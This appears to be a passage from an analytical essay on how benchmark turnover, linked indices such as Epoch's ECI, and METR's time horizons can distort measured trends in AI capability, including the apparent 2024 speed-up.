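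Selecting the best model can cause the reverse problem, and this may have affected the difficulty coefficient of Li and colleagues. The best agent in a generation is likely to be both good and lucky. When they reran that agent on the new problems, some of the luck may have disappeared, and the correction would count the lower score as extra difficulty. If luck raised the winner's score by 5% each time and vanished on the second run, ten updates would raise the coefficient by 63% even if the problems got no harder. Most problems stayed the same from one generation to the next, which would have limited the effect, but it could still help explain why the adjusted scores rose more than those on the fixed test.

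Regression to the mean can't explain a long climb in scores, because it produces a single jump when new models first take the benchmark. In the example with evenly spread chances, every later model of the same ability also scores about 20%. A further rise to 90% on the same questions must have another cause, such as greater capability, leaked answers or training aimed at the test. The risk of mistaking the first jump for progress is greatest in a chart that includes each benchmark for only a year, because that jump may be most of the rise shown.

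## Do indices that link benchmarks together solve the problem?

Linking solves part of the problem. In the hypothetical set of tracked benchmarks described above, the average score stayed at 50% no matter how fast models improved, because hard benchmarks kept replacing mastered ones. Linking uses models tested on both old and new benchmarks to estimate how much harder the new ones are, so a linked index can keep rising while the average score stays flat. But linking can't supply results that nobody recorded, and the size of each gain depends on an assumption about how scores on each benchmark rise with capability.

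### How linking works

The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They adapted item response theory, a set of statistical methods that test makers use to compare students who sat different exams. The theory normally works with answers to individual questions. For many benchmarks only overall scores were available, so Ho and colleagues treated each benchmark as a single item on which a model can earn partial credit. Their equation is the S-curve from earlier with a slope for each benchmark:

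score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here score(m, b) is the expected score of model m on benchmark b, between 0 and 1. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the S-curve function. Researchers use only the scores to estimate a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark.

Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark, a new model only on a hard one, and a third model on both. For simplicity, assume both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

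| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | not tested | 73% | 4 |

The old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is 0. The middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 2 units above the old model. It scores 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty must be 3. The new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 1 unit above that difficulty, at 4. The old and new models are therefore 4 units apart, although they never took the same test and their raw scores of 50% and 73% don't show how large the gap is. The new model would score about 98% on the easy benchmark.

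These estimates are fragile when they depend on a single linking model. If the middle model had seen leaked answers and scored 95% on the easy benchmark instead of 88%, its estimated capability would be 3, and the estimates of the hard benchmark's difficulty and the new model's capability would also rise by one unit. A single linking model also isn't enough to estimate the hard benchmark's slope. If that slope were 2, the same scores would put the new model at 3, not 4. A second model that took both benchmarks would show which slope is right. If it scored 73% on the easy one, it should score 12% on the hard one with a slope of 1, but only 5% with a slope of 2. A linked index could reveal the hidden slowdown described earlier in the same way, because the scores of models that took both generations of benchmarks would differ more on the steeper new ones.

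Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after removing any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because such a model does little to connect them. Even so, the scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A computer then took a few seconds to adjust all these values together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

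The scores alone do not fix the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the differences between them matter. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes leaves the predictions unchanged too. So Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the old language test, at 0 and its slope at 1. That left 253 numbers to estimate (179 capabilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes). On this scale, the GPT-4 of March 2023 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. The frontier advanced by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

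The public index, the ECI, uses a more convenient scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Based on the paper's estimates for those two models, one unit on the paper's scale is worth roughly 24 ECI points, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the ECI uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across different settings, such as how long the model may reason. A model tested in more settings therefore has more chances of a lucky high score.

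Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the equation, and its staff page *Alexander Barry* dates the report on the change to 4 November 2026. The new version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, keeps the same S-curve but estimates a range of plausible values for each model instead of the paper's single best value. WinoGrande no longer has a special role. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models that score very high or very low on every benchmark they took. The new version also allows for noise that differs between benchmarks and shrinks near the floor and ceiling, which deals with the weakness that Ihle and Bynke admitted in their toy model.

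The fitted slopes differ a lot between benchmarks, and a linked index corrects for this difference. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI-1 both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI-1. A model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI-1. Those gains would take two and a half years and less than one year, respectively, at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured for the frontier since the first reasoning models.

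### What linking repairs

A linked index still works when new models are no longer tested on a mastered benchmark, because it keeps the old scores. GSM8K scores, for example, still help to place the models of 2023. Harder benchmarks place the newer models, and models tested on both kinds link the two groups. The index can therefore be used to compare GPT-6.2 Astra with Llama 2 even if nobody runs GSM8K on GPT-6.2 Astra.

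Replacing an easy benchmark with a hard one lowered scores on the Intelligence Index in January 2026. A linked index also avoids this problem, because it assigns the hard test a higher difficulty, so a model should get about the same capability estimate whichever test it took.

This only works if benchmarks rank models in roughly the same order, and on the whole they do. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks that shared at least five models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI points out that some of this correlation comes from comparing models across many years. Almost any benchmark will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one, so benchmarks with scores from many years tend to produce similar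 rankings even if they would rank the models of a single year differently.

### Thin overlap and missing benchmarks

Linking two benchmarks requires models that score in the middle range on both, which can be scarce when the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. In Epoch AI's published scores for three mathematics benchmarks, only five models have results on both GSM8K and the mock AIME competition. Each model's two scores give a separate estimate of the gap in difficulty. The estimates below assume that both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

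| Model | GSM8K | Mock AIME | Implied gap in difficulty (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 90% | 1% | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 3% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) | 82% | 4% | 4.7 |

All five models score close to the ceiling of one benchmark and the floor of the other. If the first GPT-4 had scored 2% on the competition problems instead of 1%, its estimate would be 0.7 units lower. A one-point change in a score of 50% would move an estimate by only 0.04 units. The ECI does not depend on these five models alone, because it also includes benchmarks of intermediate difficulty. But a trend dataset that dropped those benchmarks would have little besides these models to connect its old results with its new ones.

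The newest benchmarks cause a similar problem at the top of the scale. If the best models all score around 1%, the equation can't tell whether a benchmark is slightly too hard for them or far too hard. A score of 1% puts the benchmark 2.3 units above the model if its slope is 2, but 9.2 units above if its slope is 0.5. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The estimates should improve as models' scores reach the middle of the range, so the top of the scale is least reliable while benchmarks are new, which is when readers most want to know how far models have to go.

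New data can therefore change old results. Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so a model's value may shift slightly after an update even if nobody has tested it again. The index has been updated many times, growing from the paper's 38 benchmarks to 41 in Epoch AI's *Overview* and 59 now. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, uses a more rigid method. It gives GPQA Diamond a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and holds the values of its linking benchmarks fixed when it adds a new generation, so that a recent benchmark with few scores can't distort the whole scale. However, any error in the fixed values stays in the index.

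No version of the method can use a benchmark that has no scores, and including a stalled benchmark may not help much. Suppose capability rises from 0 to 4 on most benchmarks, while scores on one rise only from 12% to 17%. The equation fits that benchmark well with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 20. The fit thus attributes the lack of progress to the benchmark, which looks very hard and very broad, and models' estimated capability still rises by 4. In the earlier example where 80 of 100 benchmarks never move, a perfect fit would take its whole trend from the other 20. Real fits are less clean because of noise and the penalty on extreme values. But Epoch AI says the index gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal, and a benchmark on which every model gets the same score carries none. The ECI can rise while scores on many benchmarks stay the same, so anyone who wants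 to know where AI is stuck should look at the individual benchmarks.

Turnover can also change what the single number measures. The equation assumes that one capability explains a model's scores on every benchmark, which is only roughly true. In the paper, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Burnham in which two patterns explained most of the variation in scores. One was general capability, and the other, which Burnham named "Claudiness", was being good at code but poor at vision and mathematics.

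The mix of benchmarks can therefore decide which model ranks first. In September 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. If most of the new benchmarks in a year tested coding, the general ranking could change even if the models did not. Ho and colleagues also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, though the questions would be the same.

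### How stable the estimates are

Ho and colleagues reran their analysis in several ways. The table gives the outcome of each change.

| Change to the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop some benchmarks at random, 100 times | Median growth of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64 |
| Replace the S-curve with a clipped straight line | Fit almost unchanged (R² of 0.868 against 0.864) |
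| Use another benchmark in place of WinoGrande | Small changes in capabilities and difficulties |
| Require less overlap between benchmarks | Similar capabilities, with more outliers |
| Add the sparse data from before 2023 | Growth of 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46 |
| Compare benchmarks that developers report with the rest | Capabilities 0.12 units higher on the reported ones |

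The random removals are good evidence that no handful of benchmarks produces the trend. They are weaker evidence about turnover, because benchmarks do not disappear at random. All 38 had already passed the filters described earlier, which favour benchmarks that are hard but not impossible for current models. Each of the 100 reruns used a random half of these 38, so if benchmarks on which AI made no progress were missing from the full set, they were missing from every rerun too.

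Comparing benchmarks that developers report with those they don't is a better test of that selection. Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as reported if at least one of eight developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, had ever published a score on it. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the two groups would be about equally hard, which left nine reported and ten unreported. Then they estimated each model's capability separately from each group, using a benchmark common to both to put the estimates on the same scale. They repeated the comparison with different common benchmarks and averaged the results.

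The difference of 0.12 units equals about eleven weeks of progress at the paper's rate, or 3 points on the ECI. To test whether chance could explain it, Ho and colleagues repeatedly split the benchmarks into random groups and measured the difference between the groups. Depending on the common benchmark, 10% to 37% of random splits produced a difference at least as large. They therefore found no clear sign that developers' choices inflate measured capabilities, but with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The unreported group also consisted of benchmarks that Epoch AI had chosen to follow, so benchmarks that neither developers nor Epoch AI took up could still differ from both groups.

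A clipped straight line, which rises evenly from 0% to 100% and is flat outside that range, fits the data about as well as the S-curve does, but the two imply different distances between models. On an S-curve with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% each take one unit of capability. On a straight line, the first rise takes more than three times as much capability as the second. The broad trend does not depend on which curve is used, but the size of a particular gain does, so the scores can't be used to measure that gain exactly.

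Other data support the ECI's ranking of models. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from AI agents on many benchmarks, fits a simpler statistical model in which all tasks have the same slope. Its ranking of 74 AI models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI's, and the correlations for programming and mathematics were 0.85 and 0.84. Many neighbouring models could still swap places, but a model that is strong on one scale is very unlikely to be weak on the other. The comparison used only ranks, so it does not test the distances between models.

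### Does a ten-point gain mean the same everywhere?

Epoch AI describes the scale of its index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. A single value and the absolute steepness of the trend mean nothing by themselves, but a change in steepness indicates that progress has sped up or slowed down. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index.

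Some of the paper's results support this reading. The frontier rose in a roughly straight line over time, even though the fit used no release dates. Within three families of Llama models, capability also rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), by about 0.4 units on average for each tenfold increase. A badly distorted scale would be unlikely to produce such simple patterns. But the Llama comparison covers only 12 models, and the gain from the same increase in compute was about two-thirds larger for Llama 2 than for Llama 3.1. The straight line over time is evidence of a good scale only if we already believe that progress was steady.

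METR's time horizon, another well-known measure of AI progress, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. When the ECI was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so a steady climb on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the time horizon is easier to interpret because it ties capability to something people understand, while the ECI can combine many more benchmarks because it has no such tie.

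Gregory Lewis, whom *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* lists among the critics of METR's measure, argues that neither scale measures the size of an advance. Lewis objects to the ECI because people design and choose benchmarks to separate current and near-future models, so the measuring instrument changes along with what it measures. This could hide a slowdown, as explained earlier, but Lewis accepts that the ECI's equation can in principle detect one, because it estimates slopes separately from capabilities.

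But such an index can do this only by assuming that every benchmark has the same S-curve, shifted or stretched along the scale. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and long coding tasks should all relate to capability in the same way. On Epoch AI's own charts, some benchmarks look more S-shaped than others, and the scores are too few and too noisy to determine the shape of each curve.

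Lewis concludes that, without the shared curve, the scores establish only the order of models. The table shows why with an invented example, in which two benchmarks have difficulties of 1 and 3 and the best model's scores rise each year. The last three columns give three possible scales of capability.

| Year | Score on benchmark 1 | Score on benchmark 2 | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
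| 0 | 27% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 88% | 50% | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 95% | 73% | 4 | 15 | 15 |

Progress is steady on scale A, while its pace doubles every year on scale B and halves every year on scale C. All three scales rank the models in the same order and can reproduce every score exactly. Scale A does this with the standard S-curve, which is symmetrical. Scale B needs lopsided curves. On benchmark 1, for example, going from 27% to 50% takes one unit, and going from 50% to 73% takes two. Scale C needs curves that are lopsided the other way. More scores of the same kind would not help to choose between the scales, because all three would fit those too. Choosing scale A depends on assuming that the curves are symmetrical.

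School testing has this problem too. Eight-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds cannot usefully sit the same mathematics exam, so testers use vertical scaling, which links exams for neighbouring ages through shared questions or pupils. According to Lewis, the results depend heavily on the method, and the same children can seem to improve rapidly or to level off as they get older, depending on which one is used. What the exams test also changes with age, from arithmetic to algebra, much as AI benchmarks have moved from exam questions to long tasks. School testers have more data, often hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while the ECI has a few dozen benchmarks and a few hundred models.

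Lewis also raises an objection that better data would not remove. Even a perfect scale of this kind would measure how well models answer benchmark questions, and equal gains on it would not necessarily mean equal gains in the abilities the questions are meant to test. This objection applies to every index built from benchmarks, whether or not the set of benchmarks changes.

Lewis concedes that any reasonable curve, applied to all benchmarks alike, should roughly preserve the general order of models and the upward trend. The ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple ranks, so the chart looks similar even without any information about the distances between models. But Lewis also points out that rank is a poor measure of the speed of progress. If a company released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one, the top rank would rise much more, even though AI would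 be equally capable at the end of the year.

The objection matters more if the curves would have to depart only slightly from the standard shape, and a rough calculation suggests that this is true for slow changes. Suppose we stretch scale A so that each year's gain is 10% larger than the last. After eight years, the yearly gain has more than doubled. Yet the curve required on any one benchmark stays within about two percentage points of an ordinary S-curve with a suitable slope. The typical gap between predicted and actual scores in the paper's fit was about ten points. So we can't tell from a linked index whether AI progress over a decade was steady or gradually sped up, unless we have some other reason to trust the shape of the curves.

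The distortion would have this effect only if the curves of most benchmarks leaned the same way, because errors in opposite directions would largely cancel. An abrupt change of pace is also harder to explain by the shape of the curves than a gradual one. To make steady progress look like a sudden doubling of pace, every benchmark whose range included the level of capability where the doubling appeared would need a bend at that level. A benchmark centred there would depart from the best-fitting S-curve by about six percentage points.

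## Did a change of benchmarks produce the apparent speed-up of 2024?

The change of benchmarks probably doesn't explain all of the apparent speed-up. The ECI and METR's time horizon both began rising faster at some point in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. But the benchmarks also shifted towards mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which those models are good at. Gregory Lewis argues that this shift could have made both measures rise faster. The evidence best fits a real advance in reasoning that the new benchmarks made look larger or more general than it was, though nobody has yet measured the size of this effect.

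### What Epoch AI found

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI scores of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept the 17 models that set a new record when they came out, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose the one that left the smallest errors.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the bend | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
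| Growth after the bend | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The bent line fitted better than a single straight one, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, the bent line was the better fit after the penalty in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on the penalty's size. This analysis did not test whether growth had sped up gradually instead. A bend in one index is also weak evidence by itself, since the simulation described earlier often showed an acceleration when the pace had not changed.

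The interval for the date is wide because the faster growth could be dated from either the start or the end of a lull in which the frontier hardly moved. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the best model almost a year later, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.6. Part of the speed-up is also a recovery from that unusually slow year.

A second study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight possible curves on each of four measures. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The study fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added a data point and repeated the test.

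| Measure | What it combines | Faster growth? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Dozens of benchmarks | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Software tasks of very different lengths | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, the mock AIME and other competitions | Yes |
| WeirdML index | Unusual machine-learning tasks from one benchmark | No |

For the first three, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. The result held when Epoch AI spread each gain evenly over the time between releases, which stops a run of small upgrades from looking like faster progress.

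On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark showed no speed-up because it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training for. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a speed-up.

The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming tasks, whose answers a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress on tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up as much.

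### The slopes of the new benchmarks

Lewis noticed that the number of benchmarks grew very quickly from 2024 and that most of the new ones tested mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning. In the ECI, benchmarks released from 2024 on had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The ECI's fitting method penalised extreme slopes (a technique known as regularization), and when Lewis removed that penalty, the ratio rose to about 2. These figures predate the fitting method that Epoch AI introduced in November 2026, so they may have changed.

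Steeper slopes don't necessarily distort the index, because the ECI estimates each benchmark's slope along with the models' capabilities, but the penalty could cause some distortion. Suppose models kept improving at 8 points a year while the slopes of new benchmarks doubled, and the penalty reduced the estimated increase in slope to 1.5 times. The estimated growth would then be 8 × 2 / 1.5, or about 10.7 points a year, well short of the 15.5 that Epoch AI found. This calculation is rough, partly because models tested on both old and new benchmarks would reduce the error.

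Lewis is mainly concerned about the change in what benchmarks test, which could matter more. Suppose that reasoning has always improved by 12 points a year and other abilities by 4. An index that weights the two equally rises by 8 points a year. If new benchmarks test only reasoning, and the old ones no longer separate the best models, the index starts to rise by 12 points a year, 50% faster than before, although neither ability is improving faster. Newer models then get higher capability estimates and the new benchmarks get steeper slopes, which is the pattern Lewis found.

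The comparisons with WeirdML and mathematics also fit this account. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so it contains no switch from old benchmarks to new ones, and its line has no bend. In the mathematics index, MATH Level 5 is the only main component from before 2024, and its slope is 30% to 40% lower than the slopes of the later components. Lewis thinks the bend there looks smaller than in the ECI, as expected if a smaller change in slope produces a smaller bend, but admits that this may be wishful thinking.

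Epoch AI attributes the straight line in WeirdML scores to developers not training models for that kind of work, while Lewis attributes it to the benchmark staying the same. Both explanations fit the line, so WeirdML can't show which is right. A better test would be a reasoning benchmark that also stayed the same from well before 2024 until well after it.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 jumped with the preview of o3 after years of very low results. A change in the set of tracked benchmarks cannot explain a rise on one fixed benchmark, so reasoning models brought a large advance on at least this kind of task. The jump does not prove that the pace of progress changed, since earlier progress would have been almost invisible while scores were close to zero. It is also not evidence about abilities other than reasoning.

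### A similar join in METR's tasks

Epoch AI cited METR's time horizon, which showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024, as support for its finding. Lewis replies that the two measures may share a fault, because METR's suite also combines different sets of tasks. The shortest tasks, roughly the easiest quarter of the suite, come from SWAA, which METR wrote to measure models from before 2023. Most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection of longer software tasks.

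HCAST probably has a steeper slope than SWAA, because its tasks have more steps. If so, steady improvement would raise scores slowly on SWAA's short tasks and faster on HCAST's long ones, and the trend line would bend where HCAST replaces SWAA.

Lewis offers three signs that the slopes differ. METR's fitted curve predicts more success on short tasks than models achieve. The trend is steeper when only HCAST tasks count. And if we change the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed, its estimated time horizon falls by about 25%. The estimate falls despite the better record because METR fits one curve to both sets of tasks. The extra successes on short tasks make the curve steeper, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

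These are good reasons to think that one curve does not describe both sets well, but the join seems to come too early to explain the speed-up. In the older METR results that Epoch AI used, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 36%. If METR kept all the short tasks when it later enlarged the suite, they made up about a third of the older one. GPT-4 therefore scored about what a model would get by passing only the short tasks, which puts the join at around March 2023. The best score rose only to 40% by November 2023 and stayed there until Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 48% in June 2024. Lewis's account holds only if models made little real progress in that gap. The dates are approximate, because models fail some short tasks while passing longer ones and METR may weight tasks unequally in its averages.

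*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human working time. It found that difficulty was almost the same for all tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose time horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

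This irregularity probably did not produce the speed-up either. By METR's older estimates, the best models passed through that range between March 2023 and October 2024, so easy gains there would have made progress look faster in the earlier period. The refit also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and those estimates followed METR's original line almost exactly. However, the refit gave every task the same slope, so it did not test Lewis's claim about SWAA and HCAST.

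### Replies, and tests that could decide

If the new benchmarks really are steeper, as multi-step tasks often would be, the ECI should give them steeper slopes, and the faster growth that remains may be real. The steep slopes could also be a by-product of which models took which benchmarks. A benchmark's slope is poorly measured when few scores fall in its middle range, and the penalty pulls poorly measured slopes towards zero. If the older benchmarks were the poorly measured ones, the penalty would make them look too shallow. Removing it should then have narrowed the gap between old and new slopes, but the gap widened in Lewis's refit.

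Lewis also concedes that the shift towards reasoning may be appropriate. If the most important abilities depend more on reasoning as AI gets stronger, an index that gives reasoning more weight better reflects what people care about. On that view, the ECI's speed-up is justified, but its points before and after 2024 measure somewhat different things.

In a discussion of Lewis's essay, one reader proposed refitting the ECI with other common curves, with only benchmarks older than the model being scored, or with slopes that may differ depending on whether a benchmark came before or after the model. Lewis suggested using only benchmarks with similar slopes, or only those that were informative both before and after 2024. Lewis also suggested having people rate how much reasoning each benchmark requires, then checking whether the bend disappears after adjusting for it.

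Lewis expects the speed-up to remain under a different curve and to shrink only slightly when newer benchmarks are left out. Lewis thinks that this would not fully answer the objection, but that a large change in the result would be strong evidence against the speed-up. The rule about older benchmarks would leave most of the change in the benchmarks' subject matter in place, because it would still allow scores on 2024 reasoning benchmarks to count for a model from late 2025. Keeping only benchmarks from before 2024 would remove that change, but the best models now score near the ceiling on many of those.

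Nobody seems to have published any of these refits. The nearest recent work, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), instead reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so errors in the human times are unlikely to have produced the trend. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

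### What changed in 2026

METR has changed its tasks twice since then, and the first change allows a direct comparison. In January 2026, it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest.

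| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

GPT-5's time horizon was 26 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 61 times on the new one, though neither model had changed. The individual estimates are very uncertain, and METR also changed its testing software, but it attributes most of the difference to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says this is natural when a suite grows "without having a rigid selection criteria". The essay *METR Time Horizons* nevertheless treated the faster pace as the most relevant news in the update for people who follow AI.

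The speed-up looks much the same on both suites, with growth since 2024 about 1.5 times as fast as growth since 2023 on each. This makes it less likely that the speed-up came from a few unlucky choices of task, but it does not address Lewis's objection, because both suites join SWAA to HCAST. The change of tasks did make growth since 2023 about 26% faster, measured in doublings per year. A change of that size could matter a great deal, since it is not far below the 40% acceleration that Epoch AI reported for the time horizon.

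METR soon had trouble measuring the best models even with the larger suite. In February, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In March, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older ones by less. METR (2026) explained that results were becoming more sensitive to how the curve was fitted as the suite approached saturation. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By then, the longest horizons were the least reliable part of the trend, though they matter most for judging whether growth is still speeding up.

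The second change came on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on new tasks. Some of these tasks would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. This agrees with Epoch AI's warning that the speed-up may be largest where a computer can check the answer. But we can't tell from a poor result at one date how fast models are improving, so we need later results on the same tasks.

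The ECI has continued to rise at its faster pace but has not sped up again. In data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, the frontier gained about 15 points a year from September 2024 to December 2025, and rose at about the same rate from then to June 2026. No model beat Claude Fable 5's June score of 162.5 in the following two months, and by mid-August the frontier was two points below its trend line. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September returned the frontier to the trend line.

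Anthropic's models may be an exception. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as showing that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

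The public ECI scores are consistent with a change of roughly that size. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 22 points a year between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic was three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5 in September 2025 and was in the lead by June 2026. Some of its faster growth was therefore catching up, which is why the frontier as a whole did not speed up. Lewis's objection also applies here, because adding many difficult coding benchmarks to the index would favour Claude models.

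### Do only the neat trends get published?

A reader of METR's original chart was suspicious because the time horizon had doubled about every seven months both before and after companies began racing to build better models. The reader suggested that many people might have tried to measure AI progress and only those who found a neat line had published it. This conjecture is hard to test because nobody can count the unpublished charts.

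Other readers replied that almost any measure would have risen over those years, because computing power, data and training methods all improved. That explains why the line goes up, but not why it is so straight. They also pointed out that progress in 2024 was about twice as fast as before, in which case the line is less straight than it looks.

METR and Epoch AI have both published untidy results. METR reported that human working time predicted AI success poorly on video-understanding tasks, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* notes, and Epoch AI published the WeirdML result although it did not fit the other three. METR says its policy is to publish a time horizon for any public model once it has an estimate it is confident in. That policy covers which models appear on the chart, but not other measures of progress that METR or anyone else may have tried and dropped.

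A more ordinary kind of selection clearly affects the evidence about 2024. Epoch AI says the main limit on its study is the shortage of benchmarks that cover a wide enough range of models. Most benchmarks saturate quickly, so a measure that covers several years on each side of 2024 usually has to combine old tasks with new ones. Lewis's objection therefore applies most strongly to the measures best able to show a speed-up.

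## How can a trend dataset be built and read so that turnover does not mislead?

Investment analysts and price statisticians have dealt with turnover for decades, because they have to publish figures for a whole group even as funds close and products disappear from shops. Their methods carry over to benchmarks fairly well. The main difference is that benchmarks, unlike most funds, also drop out of use because of good results.

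### What fund researchers did about closed funds

*Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1996) measured the bias by following every fund that existed at the end of 1976. It used the terms of each merger to work out what investors in the absorbed fund received, instead of letting that fund drop out. *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 2001) restated the finding that leaving out closed funds raises measured performance by 0.4 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on the length of the period. Funds typically trail the market by about 0.7 points a year after adjustment for risk, so an error of this size can make an average loss look like a gain.

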